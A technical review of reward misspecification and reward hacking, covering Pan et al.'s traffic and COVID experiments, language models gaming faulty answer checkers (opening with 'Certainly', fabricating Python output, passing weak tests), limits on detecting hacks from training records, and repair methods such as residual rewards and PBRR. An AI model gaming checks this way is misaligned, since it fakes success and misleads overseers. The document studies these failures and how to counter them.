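*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a designer who pictures typical behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with the true objective during that behaviour. Formally, the written and true rewards must be positively correlated over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the written reward gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

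Suppose ordinary drivers take 30 minutes to get to work, the best possible traffic control would cut that to 20, and a policy trained to maximise average speed cuts it to 28. The written reward is misspecified, and it is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. But Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the commute is still shorter than under the reference policy, which here is ordinary driving. Their definition also excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Its weakness is that a bad enough reference policy makes almost any result look acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this less strict definition to prove, under its own assumptions, that rewards repaired with preferences are not hackable.

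### Four kinds of mistake

Designers' errors fall roughly into four kinds:

- **An omitted cost.** A reward for pandemic policy counts infections and restrictions but not the political cost of imposing them.
- **A wrong weight.** A traffic reward includes a penalty for changing lanes, but the penalty is too small.
- **A measurable stand-in.** The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed.
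- **An exploitable bug.** The program does not compute what the designer meant it to. The NetHack test that accepted a hallucinated oracle is one case. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives others from coding, such as a checker that runs only the tests the model can see, or one that accepts printed output as evidence that a program works.

These kinds of error overlap. Leaving out a cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and a stand-in for the real goal usually leaves out the cases where the two differ. In practice, a designer can fix a wrong weight by changing one number, but has to notice an omitted cost before fixing it.

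### What more capable agents did

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the founding experiment on how errors in a hand-written reward affect the trained policy, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them with a separate formula that represented the true objective. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

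| Problem | Flaw in the written reward | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weak penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Weak penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weak penalty on health cost | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
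| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of expense | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, a self-driving car has to join a busy highway from a ramp, and the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other drivers a little, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there, so their passengers would never reach their destination. If 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 28.5, but if all 20 drive at 27 so that the last one can merge, the average is only 27.

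Pan and colleagues call such a jump in behaviour a phase transition. It makes hacking hard to predict from trends, because smaller agents trained on the same reward behave well. The traffic agent's true reward also fell when it could control its acceleration more finely, while its written reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with the movement flaw. Longer training raised both rewards at first but later did harm.

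Reward hacking occurred even where the written and true rewards were strongly correlated, as they were in most cases. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of true objective. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same problem but treated health as the true objective and a reward that stresses the cost of insulin as the flawed one.

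### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models with checkers. The checker is a hand-written supervisor whose verdict is the whole reward. Its usual error is to accept a wrong answer (a false positive).

False positives are common. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 programming tasks whose tests failed the broken code and passed the official fix. On 5,351 of them (30%), the tests also gave full reward to a plausible but wrong fix. Strengthening the tests improved the trained model's results on new tasks, although the model appeared to master fewer of its training tasks.

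*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied problems in which a model must infer a logical rule from examples. Models trained with checkers that tested only the given examples stopped inferring rules. In controlled training, a stricter checker eliminated this shortcut by also requiring the answer to hold when the problem was restated in a logically equivalent form.

A mixed reward can also go wrong quickly. In an early pilot for *CoHARL* (2026), researchers trained a language model on a mixture of test results and a judge's scores, and its rate of fabricated completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten steps. The pilot doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of the judge.

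In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an answer checker to see which ones matter. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and one of the models switched to Chinese.

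Consistent false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word and still did the arithmetic, so accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off. When the word was "python", the reward also reinforced the habits that came with the word. The models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

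The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the outcome. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low caused a plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction let through fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily in that direction. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

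### What the verdicts cannot tell a developer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such errors grow. They divide answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H, or hacks) and rejected ones (N). Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more common fastest. Training then changes the log-odds of a hack against a correct answer at the rate

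$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term, called leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it increases with $q$, because hacks receive more of the reward when they make up more of the accepted answers.

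In the simplest policy, where each group has one answer and each answer has its own parameter, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$. Hacks then grow relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of what the checker accepts. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so the leakage term can be positive and hacks can spread from a small share.

Moya and colleagues then ask whether a developer could notice this from the training record, meaning every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter value. Imagine that the checker is always right, and then that it accepts some wrong answers. If its verdicts are the same in both cases, so is the training, and so is the record. Three limits follow:

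- No monitor that uses only the record can detect whether hacks exist.
- Even a developer who knows that they exist cannot be sure from the record which accepted answers are wrong.
- No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers, because swapping the two groups would leave the record unchanged.

These are worst-case results. A programmer who reads an accepted answer can often see that it is wrong, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the verdicts.

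To test the theory, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the others wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method makes the hacks found by audits less likely, but leaves out the part of that update that would change how fast acceptance grows. With this method, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

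The experiment makes hacking unusually easy because the hint contains the shortcut and the model had practised hacks before reinforcement learning began. The guarantees assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer and that the audits are accurate and cover every hack. Partial audits worked in this task, where all the hacks were of one kind, but they might work less well against hacks of many unrelated kinds.

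### Wrong answers shared across problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, asked why some studies find that training amplifies a model's existing hacks and others find that it doesn't. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They used two versions with the same number of errors. In one, every problem had its own wrong answer, and in the other, the same wrong answer passed on all 64.

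Before training, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% were wrong when all problems shared the same wrong answer.

This happens because all the problems train the same parameters. Language-model training usually compares each reward with the average, so if a share $V$ of answers pass, an accepted answer counts as $1-V$ and a rejected one as $-V$. Suppose a share $a$ of the model's uses of a wrong answer fall on problems where the checker accepts it. The net push on that answer is then roughly

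$$a(1-V) - (1-a)V = a - V$$

With $a$ = 0.7 and a pass rate of 60%, the push is +0.1 and the wrong answer becomes more common. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, the push is −0.1 and the answer becomes rarer. A wrong answer that passes on only one problem usually has a small $a$, so training on the other 63 problems makes it rarer. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

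Two repairs that remove the same number of errors from a checker can have different effects on the trained model, so counting errors is not enough to choose between them. In one such comparison, removing the one wrong answer shared by all problems left the model 98.7% accurate, while removing scattered wrong answers left it 90.9% accurate. With a learning rate three times higher, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points.

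The 16.0% is less reliable than it looks because it averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and hacking fell slightly in the typical run. But at the higher learning rate, the shared error spread in all ten runs. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the errors, so these results don't show whether the same measure predicts hacking in large language models.

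### One error in a sum, a labeller and a gate

A racing game shows how the same mistake has different effects in different structures. The hand-written reward gives 15 points for finishing the race, which ends the episode. It also gives points for passing checkpoints, and the agent can keep circling back to pass them again, earning 25 points in 200 steps and 50 in 400. (Skalse and colleagues mention a real case in which a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.) People prefer finishing, and the preference reward for a whole episode is 10 for finishing and 6 for circling, a fixed gap of 4.

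When the two rewards are summed, the agent gets the written points plus λ times the preference reward. Finishing earns 15 written points, and the preference reward favors it over circling by 4. Circling earns 25 written points in a 200-step episode, so finishing is better only if 4λ > 25 − 15, or λ > 2.5. In a 400-step episode, circling earns 50, so λ must exceed 8.75. A designer who settles on λ = 3 after testing short episodes will get an agent that finishes. If the time limit then doubles, the agent will circle even though neither reward has changed, because the written error grows with the length of the episode and the preference gap does not.

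When the written reward acts as a labeller, it compares whole episodes, and a preference model learns from the results. Circling earns 25 points and the alternative earns 15, so every comparison between them teaches the model to prefer circling. Only human labels that outweigh the written ones on this comparison can reverse that preference. But circling for 100 steps earns only 12.5 points, so a designer who checked the labels on short episodes would find them all correct.

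When the written score acts as a gate, an episode earns its preference reward only if that score is above 20, and otherwise earns nothing. Finishing scores 15, so it earns 0, while circling scores 25 and earns its preference reward of 6. Raising the preference reward for finishing from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the agent never receives it. Preferences can still affect how neatly the agent circles.

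The hand-written points are equally wrong whether they are added to the preference reward, used to label preferences, or used to gate episodes. In a sum, a strong enough preference can outweigh the error. But a labeller or gate defines what counts as better or acceptable, and the preference reward can't correct it because that reward is either learned from the labels or applied only to the episodes the gate lets through. Correcting the error takes an outside check, such as the audits of Moya and colleagues, or a change to the rule.

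With a gate, the direction of the error also matters. If the designer lowers the threshold to 14, both behaviours pass and the preference reward favours finishing. When a gate lets through too much, good judgments later on can still select the right behaviour, but they cannot recover it if the gate has shut it out.

### When a flawed reward is still useful

An imperfect rule can still be useful if its errors are random, because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 0.6 more on average than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a perfect checker. The signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that such noise changes only the speed of learning as long as this difference, known as Youden's index, stays above zero, and that the model gets worse with training if it falls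 below zero.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how errors in the reward affect training on short Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average result was within one point of training without errors, and with 30% it was within about two. The uncertainty is larger than those gaps, and at 20% the true loss could be almost three points. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong answer was consistently rewarded, whereas real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes. When a small language model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for the real tests.

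Even repeated supervisor errors don't always harm the trained policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 Python tasks, using either the original three or so tests per task or about a hundred stronger ones. After 400 steps, the model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. The weak tests rewarded bad code, and about half of the wrong programs they accepted had real bugs. But the untrained model already made the same coding mistakes, and they did not become more common during training.

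This seems to conflict with the gain that Liu and colleagues got from better tests. One possible reason is that their agents could take up to 100 turns on a task and had far more ways to go wrong, whereas Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems. Another, which Li and colleagues suggest but have not tested, is that Zhang's errors were specific to single tasks, and training on other tasks tends to suppress such errors.

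Errors can also be harmless because the agent never goes where they are. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the written and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure improvements over that policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{written improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

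where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the reference policy's. It is zero if the two visit everything equally often. With $r$ = 0.8, a written improvement of 0.9 and $\chi^2$ = 1, the true improvement is at least 0.375. With $\chi^2$ = 4, the same written improvement guarantees nothing, because the bound falls to −0.375.

They therefore trained agents on flawed rewards with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table gives the true reward in three of the problems that Pan and colleagues had introduced, with the best penalty for each:

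| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward with penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, policies trained on each flawed reward improved on the reference policy instead of doing great harm. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. The penalty also has to cover the states the agent reaches, not just its action at each step. In the insulin problem, giving slightly less insulin each time was almost the same as following the reference policy at each step, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

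## Learning a correction to the hand-written reward

Penalising an agent for moving away from a reference policy limits the damage that a flawed reward can do, but the reward stays flawed. A designer can instead use preference labels to correct the reward itself. The written reward $r^0$ stays as it is, and a network learns a second term $r'$, called the correction or residual, so that the sum of the two agrees with the labels:

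$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

### Fitting the sum to the labels

This has the same form as the weighted sum with λ = 1, but the network learns its term differently. In *CoRe*, Ni and colleagues fit the learned reward on its own, whereas a residual model puts the whole sum into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training changes only $r'$.

Suppose people prefer clip A to clip B 90% of the time. As before, the best-fitting gap between the clips' total rewards is ln 9, or about 2.2, in A's favour. A separately trained preference reward learns that gap whatever the written reward is. A residual learns only the part that the written reward doesn't already supply. If $\Delta^0$ is the written gap and $p$ the share of people who prefer A, the residual's gap is

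$$\Delta' = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \Delta^0$$

The table compares the two methods for three written rewards. Positive numbers favour A.

| Written gap | Separate preference reward | Its sum with the written gap | Residual | Its sum with the written gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.2 | +2.2 | +4.4 | 0 | +2.2 |
| −1.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +3.2 | +2.2 |
| −3.0 | +2.2 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +2.2 |

Adding a separate preference reward counts the same preference twice when the written reward is already right. If the written reward is badly wrong, λ = 1 is too small, and the agent still has an incentive to choose B. The residual instead grows until its sum with the written reward agrees with the labels, so nobody has to choose λ.

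The written reward's units still matter because its totals now go into the Bradley–Terry formula. If a designer switches from metres to centimetres, a gap of 0.3 between two totals becomes 30. The formula then predicts a near-certain preference, and the residual has to be much larger to reverse it. The learned reward's arbitrary constant also remains a problem.

The hand-written reward matters because labels are scarce. It scores behaviour that nobody has compared yet, and the agent can learn from it before the first labels arrive. With unlimited labels on every kind of behaviour and a network that could represent any function, the sum of the written reward and the fitted correction would rank behaviour the same way whatever the written reward was.

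### Residual Reward Models

Chenyang Cao and colleagues developed this structure for robots in *Residual Reward Models*. Their network takes the state, the action and the hand-written reward for that pair as input, and outputs the correction.

They derive the method by treating the written reward as a best guess. Before seeing any labels, they assume that the true reward at each point follows a normal distribution centred on the written value, with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the most probable reward given the labels $D$ is the one that maximises

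$$\log p(D \mid r) + \log p(r)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The second, apart from a constant, is $-(r - r^0)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Since $r - r^0$ is the residual, the most probable reward is the one that minimises

$$L + \frac{(r')^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A small σ expresses strong trust in the written reward and makes corrections expensive. A large σ makes them cheap.

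In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with a simpler method, passing the network's output through the function tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. This changes the assumption about the size of the correction. The squared penalty discourages large corrections but allows them if enough labels support them. Tanh adds no penalty to a correction of 0.9, but it rules out a correction of 1.1 however many labels support it.

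The written reward therefore has to be on a similar scale, and the paper gives two different formulas for this. The formula in the main text subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The one in the appendix subtracts nothing and divides by the standard deviation only when it is greater than 1. Most of the written rewards in the experiments are distances of about a metre or less, which the second formula leaves unchanged. If a distance has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first formula would make its variation ten times larger.

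The rest of the procedure follows PEBBLE, except that the agent skips the initial period of exploring without a task. The hand-written reward guides it from the start.

### Results on robot tasks

The main tests used four simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and two simulated walking tasks from DeepMind's DM-Control. A scripted teacher provided 5,000 labels for most of the arm tasks, 10,000 for sweeping a puck into a hole, and 500 or 1,000 for walking. The hand-written reward for the arm was the negative sum of two distances, from gripper to object and from object to goal. For the walkers, it only penalized leaning over, so the labels had to provide all the information about moving forward.

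Cao and colleagues also tried starting from reward code written by GPT-5 and from a reward inferred from demonstrations by imitation learning. Residual models built on each of the three starting rewards learned faster than PEBBLE. Residual models also improved two other preference-learning algorithms, SURF and MRN.

GPT-5's code worked best on the arm tasks, but on the walking tasks it led to slower learning than the leaning penalty. Its formula for the two-legged walker shows why. The formula adds a speed term with weight 1.0 to two posture terms with weight 0.5 each, so standing still earns half of the maximum reward. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a speed factor, and standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. GPT-5's speed term is also a narrow bell curve centred on 1 metre per second, so speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second adds only about 0.001. The residual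 had to cancel part of the reward for standing still before the robot could learn to walk.

Neither the hand-written reward nor the learned preferences were enough alone. On the button-pressing and door-unlocking tasks, agents trained only on the starting reward succeeded at most 60% of the time. Adding the residual raised success to 100%, even when the hand-written reward measured only the distance from gripper to object. When the robot saw camera images instead of exact positions, success with the starting rewards alone was near zero because those rewards couldn't use the object's current position. With the residual, the robots solved both image tasks.

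Keeping the starting reward fixed also mattered. On the button task, Cao and colleagues reached 100% success by adding a residual to a fixed reward network that had already learned from demonstrations. When they instead continued training that network on preference labels, success levelled off at 20%. They found that the retrained network's gradient fell almost to zero as soon as they switched from the demonstration loss to the preference loss, so it stopped learning.

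The written reward also reduced the number of labels needed. With 5 labels per session instead of 50, or about 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Residual models built on the hand-written reward or GPT-5's code stayed at 85% or above.

#### Wrong labels

The next table gives percentage success rates on the button task for three kinds of scripted labels. The first column uses *B-Pref*'s stochastic teacher, which errs mostly on close pairs, and the other two use its mistake teacher.

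| Reward | Bradley–Terry noise | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, no labels | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Learned from labels alone | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written plus residual | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 code plus residual | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Imitation reward plus residual | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

With 10% of labels wrong, success was 98.8% with the hand-written reward and 16.0% without it. Wrong labels can distort the residual but not the hand-written reward. The fall from 71.8% to 16.0% in the second row overstates the difference between the two kinds of noise, because the runs in the first column build on PEBBLE and those in the other two build on MRN.

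This protection has limits. When 15% of the labels were wrong, training on the hand-written reward plus the residual gave a 46.0% success rate. The best starting reward in the earlier ablation reached up to 60% without labels, so using labels this unreliable may lead to worse results than using none.

#### People and a real robot

The window-opening trial with five volunteers and 400 labels used only the distance from gripper to object as its written reward. Over five training runs, the residual model learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The volunteers didn't always follow the total reward shown above each clip. In one pair that Cao and colleagues describe, most people preferred the clip with the lower total, because a clip that scores well can still look clumsy.

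For the real robot, they trained policies in simulation with scripted labels and ran them on a Franka Panda arm without further training. The written reward for the two harder tasks was again the distance from gripper to object. The table shows success rates in percent after different amounts of simulated training:

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | Residual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
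| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 600,000 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Push a cube to a goal | 800,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Pick up a cube and carry it | 600,000 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Pick up a cube and carry it | 800,000 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The written reward mostly saved time on reaching and pushing, but PEBBLE never succeeded at picking up the cube. An arm that rarely gets near the cube produces few clips in which one grip attempt is better than another, so the labels provide little information. The written reward doesn't cover lifting or carrying, but it brings the arm close enough to the cube for people, or a program, to compare attempts at both.

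### What a bounded correction can undo

The residual lies between −1 and 1, so it can change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2, by adding 1 to one step and subtracting 1 from the other. Over two 50-step clips, it can change the difference in total reward by up to 100. The residual can therefore reverse which clip the hand-written reward ranks higher if the clips' hand-written rewards differ by an average of less than 2 per step.

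That is enough to correct small errors that build up over time. In the racing game from the previous section, circling earned 50 points in 400 steps, or 0.125 per step. A residual of −0.2 on each of those steps lowers the total from 50 to −30.

A large error at a single step is harder to fix. Suppose the agent gets 22 points, after scaling, whenever it triggers a bug. The residual can remove only 1 of those points at that step, so the other 21 would have to be offset at other steps, for example by a residual of −1 on each of the 21 steps before the bug. This works only if the network can distinguish those steps from similar steps in good behaviour.

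Cao and colleagues tested a more extreme error by reversing the sign of the hand-written reward, so that the arm earned more for staying away from the button. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with a residual added to the reward reached 100% success. Within 50,000 steps, the sum of the reversed reward and the residual agreed with the scripted teacher on nearly every pair.

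The residual can correct a reversed reward while staying within its bound. Suppose the original reward rises from −0.8 at the start to 0 when the arm finishes the task, so the reversed reward falls from 0.8 to 0. If the residual rises from nearly −1 to nearly +1 over the same path, the sum rises from about −0.2 to about +1, and the agent again has an incentive to finish.

If the original reward had risen from −3 to 0, the sum would have fallen from about 2 to about 1, and the arm would still have earned more for staying away. A residual can completely reverse a written reward only if the written reward's highest and lowest values are less than 2 apart. The choice between the two normalisation formulas therefore matters. The range of any set of numbers is at least twice their standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation always produces a range of at least 2, which a bounded residual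 could not fully reverse. The experiment's success makes more sense under the appendix formula, which leaves short distances unchanged.

A reversed sign is also an unusually easy error to correct. The network receives the written reward as an input, and reversing the sign preserves all of its information, so the network only has to learn that low values are good. Even so, on the door-unlocking task, the residual model with the reversed reward learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no written reward. Cao and colleagues also report that the method still worked when the starting reward was random. Neither test covers a reward that is right in most situations but badly wrong in a few that the agent seeks out.

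### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, deals with rewards of that kind. Their method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It needs a written reward and a reference policy, which can be quite poor. One of theirs imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

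1. The program trains a policy on the current reward. In the first round, this is the written reward.
2. It records $k$ episodes from that policy and $k$ from the reference policy.
3. A labeler compares every episode from one with every episode from the other, which gives $k^2$ labels.
4. The program fits a new correction to all the labels so far and adds it to the original written reward.

Training an agent on a flawed reward is a good way to find the flaws, because the agent learns behavior that the reward overvalues. But two episodes from that agent may both contain the same exploit, and a label comparing them then records only which is slightly better. Comparing one of them with an episode from the reference policy reveals the exploit if the labeler prefers the reference episode even though the hand-written reward ranks it lower.

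Training can fit such a label by raising the reward of the preferred episode or by lowering the reward of the other one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does both equally. PBRR favours lowering, on the assumption that designers mostly err by setting rewards too high. The agent seeks out behaviour that the reward overvalues, but doesn't try behaviour that it undervalues.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically for language models trained by policy gradient, a method that makes high-reward outputs more probable. It proves that outputs with low written rewards have a negligible effect on the result. Outputs with mediocre rewards can gain probability and stall learning for a long time, so giving a mediocre output too low a reward can even speed up training.

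### The three-part loss

Let $G(\tau)$ be the discounted total of the correction over an episode τ. PBRR divides the labelled pairs into $D^+$, where the original written reward ranks the two episodes as the labeler did, and $D^-$, where it doesn't. This division never changes during fitting, because it depends only on the original reward. The correction then minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[G(\tau_1)^2 + G(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} G(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

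- The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss on the summed reward.
- The second keeps the correction near zero on both episodes of a pair that the written reward ranked correctly.
- The third keeps it near zero on the preferred episode of a pair that the written reward got wrong. The correction to the other episode costs nothing.

Here λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the correction is penalized, not how two rewards are weighted against each other. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill set both to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties weaken as the number of such pairs grows.

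Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 points to an episode in which a car blocks a highway ramp and 6 to a reference episode in which it merges, but the labeler prefers merging. Before any correction, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that preference a probability of $1/(1+e^4)$, or 0.018, and the loss is 4.02. To raise the probability to 0.90, merging must score 2.2 points higher than blocking, so the correction must favour merging by 6.2 points.

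If the two corrections can move independently, the ordinary loss changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions, adding 3.1 to merging and subtracting 3.1 from blocking, which makes the totals 9.1 and 6.9. With λ₂ = 10, PBRR's third term would add a penalty of 10 × 3.1², or about 96, for the change to the preferred episode. Leaving merging at 6 and lowering blocking to 3.8 fits the label just as well and incurs no penalty.

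The difference affects what the agent tries next. Suppose a third behaviour, such as slowing down early to let other cars through, scores 8 under the written reward, and neither correction changes that score. Under the ordinary loss, merging has the highest reward, at 9.1, so the next policy copies the reference. Under PBRR, the third behaviour has the highest reward, so the agent tries it. If it is another exploit, the next round of labels lowers its reward too.

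This process can also stop too soon. Suppose the labeler prefers the third behaviour to the reference. The written reward already ranks that pair correctly, with 8 points against 6, so the penalties hold the correction near zero and the agent keeps doing the same thing. If the best behaviour has a written total of 5, the agent never finds it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill give a small example of this failure. They also construct a case where PBRR finds the best of $n$ actions after one comparison, while choosing pairs at random takes $n/2$ on average.

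### Tests on four flawed rewards

They tested PBRR on three of the problems Pan and colleagues had used to study flawed rewards, and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Problem | Flaw in the written reward | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID restrictions | Leaves out political cost | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Stresses the cost of treatment over health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
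| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of commute time | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only three tomatoes | 361 |

All the labels came from a program that compared whole episodes by their true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. (For insulin, it compared thirds of an episode, to save memory.)

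The researchers compared PBRR with five baselines. One was an agent trained on the flawed reward with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The researchers chose its settings using the true reward, which gave it an advantage. Two others learned a new reward from labels without using the written one, one with such a penalty and one without. The last two were residual reward models, also with and without the penalty.

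After two rounds of labels, PBRR performed substantially better than all five competitors on three of the four problems. On traffic, it matched the method that learned a reward from scratch. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy on all four problems, which may not be possible for an agent constrained to stay close to a weak reference. The main results used only three runs per method, so the researchers later repeated the comparison with nine. PBRR was significantly better than every competitor in at least one round on every problem except traffic. No competitor was significantly better than PBRR at any point after labelling began.

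Learning from scratch failed on the tomato task. The true reward is given only for the first visit to each tomato. The labels consistently favoured episodes with more tomato visits, but after 1,800 labels, the learned reward was given whenever the robot was next to a tomato, even one it had already visited. The robot therefore stayed at one tomato.

#### Which parts mattered

PBRR became less stable and performed worse on all four problems when it used the ordinary loss instead of the three-part one. On the tomato task, the correction raised the reward of the three tomatoes that the reference policy visited. The robot copied those visits and left the other tomatoes alone, as in the highway example where the reward for merging rose to 9.1. The residual models still performed worse than PBRR when given the three-part loss, except on traffic. Both the loss and the choice of episodes to compare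 therefore mattered.

Removing just one of the penalty terms made a difference only on the COVID and insulin problems. The COVID results were worse without the term for correctly ranked pairs than without the term for wrongly ranked ones, and the reverse was true for insulin.

The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well as the ones in the table. This suggests that the labels are useful as long as the reference policy behaves differently from the trained agent, even if it behaves badly. The hand-written reward, however, had to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random network on the tomato task, PBRR did not recover near-optimal behaviour. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

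They also tested written rewards that undervalued good behaviour, which breaks the assumption behind the loss. PBRR still worked, but it needed more labels on the tomato task. Slightly noisier labels made no difference on the tomato task, but performance fell when they doubled the noise setting. With that change, a pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly 75% of the time.

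### Training for longer, and what the proofs cover

A repaired reward may work only for the agent used to repair it. To check, the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the final rewards for COVID, traffic and insulin. These policies were again close to the best possible after the usual amount of training. With longer training, the COVID and traffic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy got worse.

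A likely reason is that the labels cover only behaviour that earlier policies reached. An agent that trains for longer can find new, unlabelled behaviour where the written reward is still wrong. The researchers advise training the final policy for as long as the policies used during the repair. This is practical, but it means that a designer who later uses a larger network or more compute should collect labels again.

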